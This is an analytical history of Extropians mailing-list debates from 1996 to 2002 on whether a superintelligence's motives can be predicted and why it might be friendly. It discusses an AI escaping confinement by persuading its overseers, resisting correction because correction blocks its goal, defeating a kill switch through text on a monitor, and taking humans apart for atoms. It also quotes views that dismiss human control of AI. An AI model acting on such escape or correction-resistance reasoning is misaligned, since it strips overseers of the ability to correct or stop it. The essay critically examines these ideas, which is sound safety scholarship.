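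Crocker (1996), in *Goal-based AI*, claimed no particular expertise and called himself "an ordinary grunt programmer". He was willing to let the machine form any goal it liked, and even deduce that it ought to kill him, so long as its hardware made it physically incapable of acting on that deduction until it had persuaded him to trust it. Because this proposal relied on physical confinement rather than fixing the machine's values, most of Yudkowsky's objections to "protect humans" goals did not apply to it. Its weakness was that the machine could gain its freedom by persuasion, and a superintelligence might be very persuasive whether or not it deserved trust. Crocker also argued that "Evolution is stupid", since despite its head start of four billion years, human engineers could build light sensors that point the right way round, unlike the receptors in our eyes. That is a fair answer to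 the argument that nobody can succeed where evolution failed, but it does not show that engineers can design motives.

Yudkowsky's advice was to "program 'em right, give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose". Forste (1996), in *Re: Goal-based AI*, objected that nobody had adequately explained the difference between ethics and emotion, and hoped not to hear again about "the Meaning of Life", as if there were only one. Yudkowsky said he had explained the difference many times. Ethics was a goal system that justifies itself, and emotion was a set of evolved priorities. Earlier that month he had said that love and honour evolved to spread our own genes, whereas an impartial ethics treats all sentient beings alike.

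One difficulty Forste did not spell out is that the people who find impartial ethics compelling are human, with human sympathies and a long education in fairness. Yudkowsky expected the machine to lack love and honour, because evolution had produced them, but still to care about all sentient beings. A machine without love and honour might well lack that concern too.

### What a Power would find worth doing

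Yudkowsky's confidence came from a theory about goals, which he had begun to set out in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". There he defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it can see as obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. He expected a mind with enough computing power to pass through a "Perceptual Transcend", after which everything it could previously have invented would be obvious. It would then see the whole of human knowledge in a flash, as we see a picture. When Sullivan asked how he could extrapolate to minds so far beyond ours, Yudkowsky replied on 3 December that there were 20 kilobytes of reasoning behind the sentence "The Powers will be ethical".

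The reasoning starts with a man who crosses a room to get a tissue so that he can blow his nose and stop an itch. Each goal gets its value from the next, and checking these justifications is useful because he doesn't need to cross the room if a tissue is within reach. But the chain stops at the itch, which is unpleasant only because evolution made it so. Yudkowsky thought that a mind that questioned every goal, as any mind past the Perceptual Transcend would do automatically, would look for a goal that justified itself. He called this goal the Meaning of Life and compared it to the First Cause, which supposedly has no cause of its own. Since the goal would depend on nothing else, it would not depend on who was looking for it, and every Power would find the same one. Until a Power found it, its "Interim Meaning" would be to keep looking.

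This was his answer to the question Hanson had put to Clemmensen. On this view, all superintelligences would converge because they would all discover the same fact. But having the concept of a self-justifying goal does not show that one exists. The malaria program would have no further reason for wanting to cure malaria, and it could carry on without one. Hara Ra (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, quoted Yudkowsky's admission that he could not disprove the existence of Powers "not bound by ethics", and remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology.

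The theory mattered in practice because it determined how much the makers' values counted. Sullivan thought they might count for a lot. He wrote that everyone would die if Nazi scientists triggered the Singularity, whereas "nice" people might produce something that spared him. But if every Power ends up with the same ethics, it hardly matters who builds the first. Yudkowsky accordingly listed whether the Powers would be ethical among the problems that could wait until after the Singularity, and wrote that "of course" was enough of an answer for now. Two years later, he could think of only three people he might trust, including himself, and wrote that he would trust an AI over any of them.

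Yudkowsky also expected the Powers to cooperate with one another. In February 1997 Crocker argued that other complex beings would use resources at his expense if they could, so he should develop technology to defend himself. Yudkowsky took this as a plan to stamp out rivals, and warned that the rivals might strike first. He preferred to take it as an axiom that any two Powers would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. He thought the way to secure cooperation was to outlaw coercion, a policy he identified with "capitalist Libertarianism". Calling cooperation an axiom assumes the point at issue, and a ban on coercion needs somebody strong enough to enforce it. The threat of a first strike might restrain two equals, but it would do little to protect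 a human from a Power.

By 1998 he had a more formal argument. It formed part of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished "tome" of 210 kilobytes that Yudkowsky (1998) announced to the list in September, with sections on "Interim Goal Systems" and on a "Prime Directive" of "No Asimov Laws". He explained the core of it to Bostrom in February 1999. Suppose that an AI starts with no goals and does not know whether anything is worth doing. Let *p* be the probability that at least one goal has real value. The AI compares two actions, which would be worth *a* and *b* if something does matter. If nothing matters, both are worth zero. Their expected values are therefore

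*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pa*  and  *p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pb*.

As long as *p* is above zero, however small, the first action is better whenever *a* is greater than *b*. So the AI can act as if something matters without believing that it does. If the AI also knows that thinking about a goal generally helps to achieve it, it has a reason to think about the unknown goal, and a machine that began with no goals now has one. Yudkowsky warned that such interim goals could conflict with any the programmers had imposed.

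The arithmetic is correct, but the supergoal that was supposed to emerge from logic was already in the machine's rule for making choices. Somebody had to build the machine to choose whichever action has more real value. A program built to choose whichever action is more likely to cure malaria could go through the same reasoning about *p*, but the result would not affect its choices.

Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, found another gap in the argument. Yudkowsky had considered only the possibilities that some goals have objective value and that no goal has any value, but a goal might also have value for one agent and not for others. Unlike the case where nothing has value, this one does not contribute zero to the sum, so it does not drop out of the calculation. If an AI broke Fabulich down for spare parts, it might be true both that the result was good for the AI and that it was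 bad for Fabulich, in which case he had no reason to help build it.

Bostrom proposed a compromise in the same February exchange. Programmers could give the AI respect for human rights as a fundamental value and leave it free to think about morality. If there was an objective morality, the AI would discover it and change its values to match. Yudkowsky said he could accept this, but he would rather give the AI knowledge from which it would work out the right goals itself. He thought an AI with both programmed goals and goals it had worked out itself might go insane over a mere difference in priorities.

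Yudkowsky (1998) had a further reason to expect imposed goals to lose out to rational ones. In *Singularity Analysis*, he wrote, "Truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies ..." As an AI repeatedly rebuilt itself, a goal that fitted everything else it knew would keep returning, while an arbitrary goal would be gone for good once it dropped out. He put the chance at 85% that, at least for AIs humans could design, there was a point beyond which the rational goals were certain to win. He thought people who expected to still enjoy chocolate as superintelligences were engaged in wishful thinking. In a February 1999 post, *Summary*, he wrote, "Whack an arbitrary goal and it falls apart," and presented this as "pure systems logic" that had nothing to do with morality.

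In this form the argument no longer depends on a resentful machine, and a goal stored in one place is easy to damage, which is a real engineering problem. But false beliefs tend to fail because the world contradicts them, and it is hard to see what would contradict a goal. An AI that wanted to keep an arbitrary goal could also store copies of it and check them after every change. The point about reliability supports a prediction that the AI would be good only if we also assume that moral questions have true answers and that learning those answers would motivate any mind.

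Yudkowsky did not retract that premise until after 2000, but by 1998 he had stopped assuming that it was good news for people. In *Singularity Analysis*, he admitted that he had said the Powers would be ethical without "the faintest idea" of what "ethical" meant. He now thought human survival depended on whether a superintelligence would need our atoms and whether it would consider us valuable, and he saw excellent arguments on both sides that changed from month to month. If it needed the atoms and did not value us, he wrote, "we're dead". In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he was still sure the Powers would be ethical but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater".

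## 1998: can the motives of a superintelligence be predicted?

In July 1998 the list turned to the more basic question of whether anyone can predict what a superintelligence will want. In a thread called "The Singularity", Clemmensen described the motives and actions of such a mind as "intrinsically unpredictable", and joked that this was the consensus of a radical community consisting of himself and perhaps Leitl. He saw no reason to predict hostility, kindness or indifference, but he hoped for kindness and thought the potential benefit was worth the risk.

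If he was right, forecasts that a superintelligence would act like a dutiful child or a rebellious slave were worthless, and so was any other forecast of its motives. He wasn't quite consistent about this, because he also called the risk worth taking. That judgment requires weighing the chance of a good result against the chance of a bad one, which he had just said nobody could do.

### Seven motives and no way to weigh them

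Hanson, then at Berkeley, replied that the claim was clearly false if Clemmensen meant it literally. Clemmensen agreed, but wrote that he could think of no reasonable way to defend any probability he assigned. He thought only the laws of physics would limit what a superintelligence could do. Within those limits it would follow its motives, which humans might not even be able to understand.

Clemmensen gave seven examples of possible motives and the actions they might lead to. A superintelligence that wanted more intelligence quickly might turn the solar system into a computer. One that wanted intellectual diversity might upload everybody by force and run an evolutionary program on the copies. One that wanted long-term power might send out self-copying probes in all directions. It might want to die and switch itself off, or decide that superintelligences are bad and destroy humanity along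 with itself. It might want to see the end of the universe, and keep accelerating so that less time would pass for it on the way. Or it might like humanity as it is, go into hiding and suppress any research that could produce a rival. Clemmensen knew of no way to say how likely each motive was, or how likely the action was given the motive. He also wondered whether the human concept of a motive would apply to such a mind.

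The list is a useful reminder of how few possibilities the family and slavery comparisons cover. But having no defensible probabilities is different from having equal ones, and Clemmensen blurred the two a day later when he referred to "our uniform probability distribution". If the seven motives are equally likely, the superintelligence destroys itself with probability 2/7, or about 29%, because two of the seven end that way. If those two are merged into a single motive, "it wants to stop existing", the probability drops to 1/6, or about 17%, even though nobody has learned anything new about superintelligences. A uniform distribution depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, so it is as much a guess as any other forecast.

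Hanson then asked whether he could forecast the year 2098 no better than an ancestor of his could have in 1898. Leitl said that this was essentially so, if the singularity came before 2098. Hanson listed things that both could try to forecast, such as how many descendants the ancestor would have, how long they would live and how much they would weigh. A forecaster can do better by giving a higher probability to whatever turns out to be true, without ruling anything out. The ancestor would presumably have been sure that his descendants would weigh about as much as he did. Someone who has heard of uploading would consider a wider range of weights, and so might do better. Clemmensen agreed but thought this was a small achievement. He said it made them better forecasters than Mark Twain, who would have considered only human futures, but still gave them no way to choose among the nonhuman ones.

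Hanson had pointed out that Clemmensen probably couldn't work out the temperature of a black hole either, though other people could. Clemmensen replied that he could look that up or ask an expert, then check the answer against basic physics. He said there were no experts on the motives of superintelligences, and he doubted that even the psychology of human motivation was reliable enough to use. This was a fair reply, and Hanson now needed to offer a method for predicting those motives.

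### Selection effects and legacy motivations

Hanson had already asked why Clemmensen tied motives so closely to intelligence. Hanson thought that intelligence hardly changes a creature's primary purposes, though it may change its tactics as the creature learns the consequences of its actions. This is close to the orthogonality thesis. Clemmensen answered that human motives are much more complicated than those of ants, and that a superintelligence's would be proportionately more complicated. But ants and people have also evolved separately for hundreds of millions of years, which could account for the difference in motives. Complicated motives can also be partly predictable. For example, nearly everyone will want to eat tomorrow.

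On 20 July Hanson proposed predicting the motives of future beings from selection effects and legacy motivations. Selection effects make some motives common in a given situation because they help their holders persist and multiply. Legacy motivations are inherited. Descendants of present creatures, he wrote, will probably keep many of their ancestors' motives, "translated to a new context". Both factors make a wish to colonize space likely and, apart from some odd translations, a wish to die unlikely.

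He thought intelligence could affect motives in two smaller ways. Intelligent creatures can foresee what selection will favour, and those that want to be among the winners can adopt it early. They may also try to reduce their inherited preferences to a few simple principles. Otherwise he saw no reason for greater intelligence to change motives much. But simplifying preferences could change motives more than he allowed. For example, someone who loves her children, likes her neighbours and pities strangers might reduce these feelings to a rule about the welfare of every sentient being, and following that rule might lead her to neglect her children.

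Hanson's appeal to legacy is the part of his method closest to ordinary anthropomorphism, because it begins with what people want. But it also gives a cause, since an upload would have human motives because someone copied a human brain. Clemmensen expected the first superintelligence to begin as a collaboration between a computer and at least one person, and the argument suits this scenario well because that person's wants would be there from the start. For a seed AI that programmers write from scratch, "descendant" is only a figure of speech until somebody explains how the programmers' motives get into the code. "Translated" is also vague, since a fondness for children might become a wish to make copies of oneself or a wish to look after young minds, and these lead to very different futures.

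Selection needs no resemblance to people at all. Imagine a hundred lineages of machines, each with one member at the start. One lineage wants to expand and doubles in number every period, while the other 99 stay the same size. After *n* periods, the expanders' share of all the machines is

2ⁿ ÷ (2ⁿ + 99).

| Periods | Expanders | All machines | Expanders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
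| 5 | 32 | 131 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 | 227 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,123 | 91% |

No machine's motive has changed. Someone who knew the growth rates and knew that copies inherit the motive could predict, without knowing anything about machine psychology, that a machine picked at random after ten periods would probably want to expand.

If we replace the hundred with a single machine that makes no copies, its motive has a share of 100% at the start and 100% after ten periods. This is true whether it wants to expand, prove theorems or cure malaria, because there are no machines with other motives for it to outnumber. We can still infer a little from selection. A machine that wanted to die would be gone, so one that is still running probably doesn't want to die. But we can only infer this after the machine has been running, which is too late for the people who need to know what it will want before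 they switch it on.

### One mind or many

Clemmensen objected that evening that selection applies to populations and requires replication and mutation. He doubted that there would be a population of superintelligences, and thought it irrelevant anyway, since "only one SI is important to us: the one generated in our singularity". He added that Hanson had neglected a superintelligence's control over its own motives. It might choose to keep the motives it inherited, but he thought this "by no means certain, or even likely". He then noted that his own rules did not allow him to assign a probability either way.

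Clemmensen expected only one superintelligence because he thought the first would improve so fast. In May he had written that a person working with a computer could improve the computer's half of the partnership so quickly that the pair would take over the world before a second superintelligence appeared. This is a claim about engineering and economics, not about what the winner would want. Hanson was puzzled by it. He asked whether this grand "singular" entity would have no replication or mutation in any of its parts, and whether it would use modules to cope with complexity. He suspected that this was the key to their disagreement, and it was still a large part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky when they debated AI in 2008.

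Hanson's question about parts does not settle the matter. The human body contains trillions of cells that copy themselves with small errors, and selection among them sometimes favours the ones that multiply fastest, which results in cancer. The body's defences against cancer mostly work for decades. A superintelligence might control its modules better or worse than the body controls its cells. If it controlled them well enough, selection among them would have little effect on what the whole mind wanted.

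Hanson replied that rewriting motives was nothing new. Cultures have long had a good deal of control over what they teach their young to want, and selection has still had a large effect on which cultures we see today. This holds as long as there are many cultures. In the doubling example, suppose that in every period a tenth of the expanders' copies edit out the wish to expand and stop multiplying. On average, the remaining expanders then grow by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. After ten periods there are about 357 of them among 545 machines, or 66%. If half the copies edited it out, the number of expanders would on average never rise above one. Rewriting therefore weakens selection in a population, and may cancel it if it happens often enough. Selection doesn't act on a lone mind, and a single edit could change all its motives.

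The lone mind would still need a reason to edit its motives, and like the malaria program, it would judge any change by the motives it already had. Clemmensen partly recognized this when he glossed "choose to" as "be motivated to". The legacy half of Hanson's method therefore matters more than Clemmensen allowed, at least for the first edits.

### The paper on interstellar colonists

During the thread, Hanson offered his paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which he had announced on the list in March, as an example of a prediction from first principles. The paper describes colonists who spread from star to star. Each colony grows for a time on local resources and then launches "seeds" towards more distant stars, and many of the seeds die on the way.

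Clemmensen praised the paper, but objected that it assumed a superintelligence that wants to expand and is not singular. It does assume that the superintelligence is not singular, but not that it wants to expand. The colonists can start with almost any values, so long as those values vary or can mutate, colonies are free to act on them, and nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed star systems. Hanson replied that he assumed only that some parts of our descendants do expand, and that they vary somewhat in how they do it. If the process lasts long enough, the colonists at the frontier will be those whose behaviour keeps them there.

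The paper's first result shows how little this depends on what anyone wants. Suppose that colonies at the leading edge launch 100 seeds each and that two survive. An impatient colony could launch earlier, with only 50 seeds, and still expect one survivor. Its descendants would maintain their numbers, pull ahead and become the new leading edge. Colonies keep launching earlier with fewer seeds until, at a stable frontier, an average of only one seed per colony survives. The colonists may find this as wasteful as we do, but any who slow down fall behind the frontier.

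The paper assumes that colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the frontier instead of settling down to build something that lasts. Hanson admitted that he had not carefully considered slower waves of colonists with different values, and he left coordination among colonies for later work. In March the programmer Wei Dai had asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model. So even with many superintelligences, this kind of selection might be little help in predicting the motives of those that live far from any competitor, and it is no help in predicting the motives of the first one on Earth.

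### Leitl's gods and Finney's insects

Leitl shared Clemmensen's doubts. He wrote that he could reason from evolution but had no idea whether it would still apply. He thought long-range forecasts were dangerous because they give people a false sense that they can plan sensibly. He suggested that the people most worth hearing, if anyone was, were ecologists who studied food webs and researchers in artificial life, but that their forecasts would be unreliable too. When Hanson asked why whatever emerged from the singularity should be incomprehensible, Leitl said that this was part of the definition of a god, and that a posthuman he could predict would be clockwork. Hanson answered that there are many possibilities between clockwork and an incomprehensible god, and asked why anyone should expect such gods to exist. The next day Leitl made forecasts himself, arguing from selection even though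 he had just said it might not hold. He wrote that species that evolved as software might pass through a generation in a microsecond or less, and that matter could be reworked in minutes or hours, so humanity would have no chance to adapt.

Finney found a better way to describe the region in between. He objected to the common argument that we could no more understand a posthuman than an insect can understand us. Insects probably don't understand anything, he pointed out, so their failure to understand humans proves little. He proposed looking at their instincts instead. A butterfly's instincts amount to a rough model of the world, with flowers to approach and large animals to avoid. The model predicts humans quite well in its own terms, since people do sometimes try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do better still, and thrive on us. Finney argued that people might likewise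 draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without following their thoughts, and he suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection might supply a few.

The argument refutes the claim that a much greater mind must be unpredictable in every respect, but it gives less reason to expect that people could predict the first one they met. Butterflies avoid large animals because, over many generations, those that failed to do so left fewer offspring. Those instincts did not prepare them for insecticide, and people facing the first superintelligence would likewise have had no earlier ones to learn from. The butterfly also predicts behaviour without guessing at motives, since it flees the same way from a collector, a child and a cow. This method works for Hanson's colonists, whose behaviour follows from competition whatever they feel about it, but it is little help with a mind that has no competitors.

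Hanson liked the analysis but found another part of the comparison more disturbing. People kill ants because they can't give them instructions and so have little use for them. If we could offer ants a cup of syrup for picking up the dust inside a chalk line, he wrote, we would love them. Software is often dumber than an ant, yet it survives in libraries because other programs can call on it. Humans can take instructions about almost anything, so transhumans could easily tell us what they wanted done. They would find us useless only if we couldn't do it, or if a competitor could do it more cheaply. The second condition is a serious one, since tractors displaced horses in this way. Hanson also assumed that the stronger party would pay for work and leave the workers' property alone, but his argument gave no motive or restraint that would make it do so.

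Gerhard Kessell-Haak, another subscriber, preferred an analogy with chimpanzees, which have fairly complex social lives and a simple sense of self, to one with ants. The chimpanzee analogy would make posthumans seem more like us and easier to understand. Nobody could measure how much posthumans would differ from people, so the choice of animal mostly reflected how strange a person already expected posthumans to be.

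### The September discussion

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he organised a more formal one. In August he announced in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in up to 1,500 words. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list. The invitees, whom Hanson named in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, included Minsky, Moravec, Drexler and I. J. Good as well as Clemmensen, Leitl and Yudkowsky.

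The discussion was about Vinge's idea of the singularity, from *Technological Singularity* (1993). Several of the thirteen participants attacked the claim that nobody can know anything about the world after superhuman minds arrive. Bostrom called it a mental block. He argued that if it were true, people would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not foresee the effects of their actions. He expected a superintelligence to have the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. He saw nothing implausible in one whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build it. He thought the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and adopt a worthier goal was at most a law of human psychology, and perhaps not even that.

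Bostrom's account fills the gap that Clemmensen had found in Hanson's. It explains the motives of a single machine with no ancestors or rivals by who designs it and what values they give it. It also gives a reason to expect expansion even without selection, because a machine that wants as many park benches as possible can always use more matter. The account depends on the designers' ability to install the values they intend, and in 1998 Bostrom treated failure at this as an accident that would require a serious mistake. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view that human-level minds could understand greater ones in a general way, but he still felt intuitively that they could not.

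Finney posted his insect argument again on 7 September. Yudkowsky replied with his two questions about atoms and human value, and added a third, whether the superintelligences would upgrade us by force. Finney's simple conclusions don't answer these questions. A butterfly can do well without knowing whether people value butterflies, but the long-run survival of its species may depend on whether they do.

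### Selection as an alternative to analogy

The doubling example would apply equally to bacteria or fast-food franchises, so it is hard to call it anthropomorphic. Hanson was also quick to notice projection in others. In 2003 he complained that list member Robert Bradbury, who expected advanced life to make itself invisible and stay at home, had attributed his own desires to nearly all advanced life.

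Hanson again relied on human arrangements when he moved from growth rates to institutions. In July 1998 he had written that today's experts on banking already know things relevant to banking after the singularity. Clemmensen guessed that banking would be irrelevant to a singular superintelligence, and Leitl remarked that there might be none. Banks are useful where many parties with separate funds want to lend and borrow. The dispute was over whether there will be such parties after the singularity, and expertise in banking can't settle that.

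Writers can also use arguments from selection to reach whatever conclusion they already favour. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who argued in 1984 that the vast distances between stars would force every civilization to live within limits. Only those that swapped material growth for other goals would survive, and they would fill the galaxy with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Hanson's colonists instead spread rapidly through the galaxy, using up its resources. The two disagree over conditions that someone could investigate, such as what interstellar travel costs, whereas nobody can investigate in the same way whether a machine is more like a child or a slave.

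Later work has made some of these conditions more precise. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so pass through many generations, which gives selection time to work. Colonists who travelled much further at each step would have few generations, and selection might lead them to different strategies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) made the forecast depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. He wrote that genes cooperate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but that they compete on larger scales, and that this competition lets biologists predict behaviour from selection. Clemmensen's lone superintelligence would be the extreme case of coordination, so predicting its motives would require knowing how it began.

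## 2000 to 2002: why would an AI want to be friendly?

In September 2000, subscribers to the Extropians list began discussing a single machine whose first motives depend on the people who build it, the case that selection effects could not settle. Yudkowsky hoped to build such a machine. A thread that began by congratulating him and others became a dispute titled *Why would AI want to be friendly?* and continued into October. A subscriber who posted as Zero Powers (2000) understood why people would want a friendly AI, but asked why the AI would want to be friendly to people.

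Most of the answers were analogies to humans, and Yudkowsky objected to nearly all of them. On the list he answered the analogies one at a time, and his replies varied in quality. He set out his objections systematically the following year in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

### Boredom and exploitation

Zero Powers tried to answer the question by imagining being the machine. Powers thought it would probably feel that people were not worth its time and, worse, were exploiting it by bringing it their "puny, little problems" when it could be out exploring. Yudkowsky replied, "That is how *you* would feel." He wrote that humans evolved to have goals and beliefs biased in their own favour, along with social perceptions for catching cheats and avoiding exploitation. These traits helped our ancestors, but we can't infer from them what a superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky had said much the same in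 December 1999, when Burch predicted that any AI able to replace a human "won't work for free".

The reply removes the grounds for the forecast but does not show that a machine would lack such feelings. Zero Powers later urged Yudkowsky to try putting himself in the AI's shoes, and Yudkowsky answered, "And it was at this point that I gave up." Zero Powers retorted that if nobody could even begin to imagine an AI's motives, people had better never build one. That was a reasonable response to a critic who kept ruling out forecasts, and it put the burden on Yudkowsky to offer one of his own.

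Zero Powers also argued that a superintelligence would need curiosity, because otherwise somebody would have to feed it everything it knew, and that a curious mind would not spend its time granting wishes. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could seek knowledge in order to grant the wishes better. It would need goals and an ability to model reality, but it would not need to feel pleasure at discovering each new solar system. The malaria program, for example, would study mosquitoes for as long as that seemed likely to help and would ignore comets.

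He still holds this view. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, explains it in more detail. A mind without curiosity could notice that investigating strange noises is useful more often than investigating discoloured patches of soil, and divide its time accordingly. The supplement allows that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. He did not allow for this in 2000, though his argument needed only the weaker claim that a machine can investigate things without enjoying it.

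Late in the thread he explained that curiosity makes a mind better at manipulating reality and therefore "more efficiently Friendly". Zero Powers pointed out that it would make an unfriendly mind more efficient too. Both were right, because curiosity that serves one supergoal will also serve any other. Its presence is therefore no reason to expect either kindness or desertion.

### "For lack of anything better to do"

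Yudkowsky ended his first reply by predicting that, if all supergoals are ultimately arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask, "for lack of anything better to do". He thought arbitrary supergoals were the default scenario.

That doesn't follow, and the idea of a mind that helps people because it has nothing else to do is itself rather anthropomorphic. A goal is arbitrary, in this sense, if no argument would oblige every mind to adopt it. The malaria program's goal is arbitrary, but working on malaria always serves that goal better than running errands for people. A machine with no goals would not obey either, since a request gives it a reason to act only if its goals already favor fulfilling requests. The forecast holds for a machine designed to adopt its makers' suggestions until it finds something better. Yudkowsky probably had such a machine in mind, because it resembles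 the one in his 1998 argument about interim goals, but its obedience comes from its design.

Yudkowsky gave a better answer two days later, after Jon Reeves, who usually only read the list, suggested asking instead why an AI would want to be *un*friendly. Reeves argued that exterminating or enslaving several billion people would take a lot of time and energy, and that most sapient beings seemed to value diversity. Yudkowsky agreed that the machine would have no motive for hostility, but thought the danger was that it would see no particular difference between humans and other matter and would use us for "spare parts". Reeves's point about effort therefore matters only if leaving people alone would take even less effort, a question that Soares took up many years later in *But why would the AI kill us?*.

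Yudkowsky said that "most sapients" in the claim about diversity could only mean "most humans", and that the claim was not true even of them. He argued that valuing diversity was a supergoal, and that anyone who expected to find it in "an arbitrary piece of source code" had to explain how it got there. Friendliness to humans would be there because "the programming team put it there." This is the right test, and his earlier forecast fails it, because there is no more reason to expect an arbitrary piece of source code to do what people ask than to expect it to value diversity.

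An AI that did as asked might still do something terrible. One subscriber half remembered a story about robots ordered to make humans happy. Christian Weisgerber identified it as a story by Williamson in which the robots use drugs and lobotomy where necessary. Andrew Lias asked what would stop a machine that wanted people to survive and be happy from rewiring their brains so that they could feel only delight. He admitted that the example was a science-fiction cliché, but his real worry was that any definition of friendliness might have consequences that nobody with human-level intelligence could foresee.

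When another subscriber, Emlyn, raised a similar worry, Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI would not *want* to disobey the spirit of its rules. He wrote that programmers should therefore not hunt for loopholes as they would with an untrustworthy human. This addresses the worry about a machine that looks for ways around instructions it dislikes, but Lias's machine could do harm in good faith, by fully carrying out a mistaken description of what people want.

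Zero Powers asked what would happen when a sentient AI began to wonder why it existed and whether it was fair for ignorant humans to give it orders. "Won't it read Rand?" Powers asked, referring to Ayn Rand, the novelist who taught that selfishness is a virtue. A subscriber called xgl replied that self-interest is an evolved adaptation and fairness mostly a human concept. Yudkowsky split the problem into two cases. If there is no objective morality, he argued, the AI's existential questions have no answers, and it would keep its programmers' suggestions because it would have found nothing better. It would not suffer over the pointlessness because it would lack the machinery for that. If there is an objective morality, "the initial suggestions will get junked anyway".

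The first half is sound for a machine built this way. Zero Powers responded to the second half by asking whether Yudkowsky was "pretty much conceding" that there was little assurance of a human-friendly AI. Yudkowsky was conceding this, because his scheme protected people only if moral truth did not exist or turned out to favour them, and he had no evidence about whether either condition held.

### Debt, childhood and the market

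Lorrey, who in 1996 had recommended raising machines as our children, now wrote that a superintelligence developed by humans would quickly grasp that it owed its existence to its creators, was living through a constrained "childhood/adolescence", and needed their help to become independent. It would learn market principles and solve people's problems in return for processing power and autonomy. If one turned out to be a psychopath, an oversight system would put it down.

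Yudkowsky asked where the machine's desire for independence came from, since Lorrey had assumed it without explanation. He called the market story "seriously over-anthropomorphic". Lorrey had also argued that a machine made by humans is a product of millions of years of evolution. Yudkowsky replied that the machine, like a hammer, would be made by beings that evolution had shaped, and that nobody could conclude from this that it would share their behaviour.

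Lorrey's second attempt was much better because he offered a cause. He wrote that the first superintelligence would probably borrow many processes from the human mind, since programmers hate to start from scratch when working code exists. Its only sources of information would be those of human civilization, so he expected it to show strongly human characteristics, at least for a while. Like Hanson's legacy motivations, this explains how a machine could acquire human traits. But as with Moravec's cultural inheritance, it is a stronger reason to expect human knowledge than human motives.

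Yudkowsky said that he too took a lot from the human mind but did not use it blindly, and that the self-serving parts were not subtle. A programmer who writes each part of a mind by hand can perhaps leave those parts out, but one who copies large sections of a working mind, or lets a machine absorb human behaviour wholesale, may not know which parts have been included. Lorrey also argued that any intelligent being is curious, citing dolphins and apes, and would therefore want to leave the "jar" it grew up in. Yudkowsky replied, "You just cited a bunch of evolved organisms. Non sequitur."

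Brent Allsop made the debt to one's makers more attractive by imagining that a pack of dogs had created us. He thought we would long to share their sense of smell, and in return would help them to see colour. He could not see why anyone would completely abandon their makers. Even if we gave them a smaller share of our attention as we grew, the total could still increase, since 0.1% of a billion (a million) is far more than 1% of ten (a tenth). The arithmetic works for any share above zero, but Allsop gets a share above zero only by assuming that the superior mind has his own affection for dogs. More attention would not necessarily be welcome either, since people also give a great deal of attention to laboratory mice.

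Leitl attacked the idea that AIs would feel indebted to humans by asking whether humans honour such debts. Samantha Atkins suggested that an AI might respect us as its progenitors, though she admitted that this argument would do little for chimpanzees. Leitl asked whether she had any sentimental attachment to cyanobacteria, since "they're our progenitors, too". J. R. Molloy thought that AIs would love people for making them happy. Leitl replied that this could work only while AIs and humans were equals, because "You can't reciprocate to a god in any meaningful way", as Atkins quoted him. He said he saw no rational reason to be nice to those who cannot reciprocate, but that he was nice anyway, being "only human". Atkins quoted this remark in a reply.

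Leitl's objection defeats any forecast that relies on an exchange of favours, but not friendliness as a supergoal, because an AI that wanted people to flourish would have a reason to help them even if they couldn't return the favour. He treated reciprocity as the only rational ground for kindness, which is true only of agents that don't care about others.

### Why the builder should be friendly

When Lorrey brought up oversight, Yudkowsky responded with his most unusual claim, that "control" is itself an anthropomorphism. He argued that a slavemaster controls a human who already has desires that conflict with the master's. In his view, an AI's builders should not build an AI with opposed desires in the first place, so they should not be planning to control one.

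This is a good criticism of anyone who assumes that an AI would have a fully formed personality before anyone restrained it. But people also put controls on things that have no desires. Engineers fit reactors with control rods because reactors can run out of control, as could an AI with a wrongly written goal. It might even resist correction without valuing freedom, because correction would prevent it from reaching its goal. Lorrey's kill switch addresses that problem, regardless of the objection about slavemasters. Yudkowsky separately objected that the switch would not work, because even one line of text on a monitor in a guarded laboratory would let a superintelligence affect the world through the people who read it. This objection concerns the machine's abilities and could apply whatever its motives.

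Yudkowsky also said that nobody could build a friendly AI without being its friend. Zero Powers thought Yudkowsky was making the same error he kept finding in others. Powers argued that friendship and reciprocation are evolved human constructs too, and asked why an AI should return its builder's friendship. He also asked how anyone could teach an AI friendship without teaching it about enmity, or reciprocation without suggesting cheating.

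Yudkowsky denied that he had said any such thing. "The AI does not 'reciprocate'," he wrote, and expecting it to would be anthropomorphic. His claim concerned what a builder's attitude does to the builder's work:

1. Someone who is friendly towards the AI will want to tell it the truth and help it understand.
2. The AI can then correctly conclude that its programmers are trustworthy, and will accept their help in finding its own mistakes.
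3. A programmer who regards the AI as an adversary will be tempted to give it reasoning that the programmer would not accept personally.
4. The AI will then diverge from its makers, because what they have told it does not hold together.

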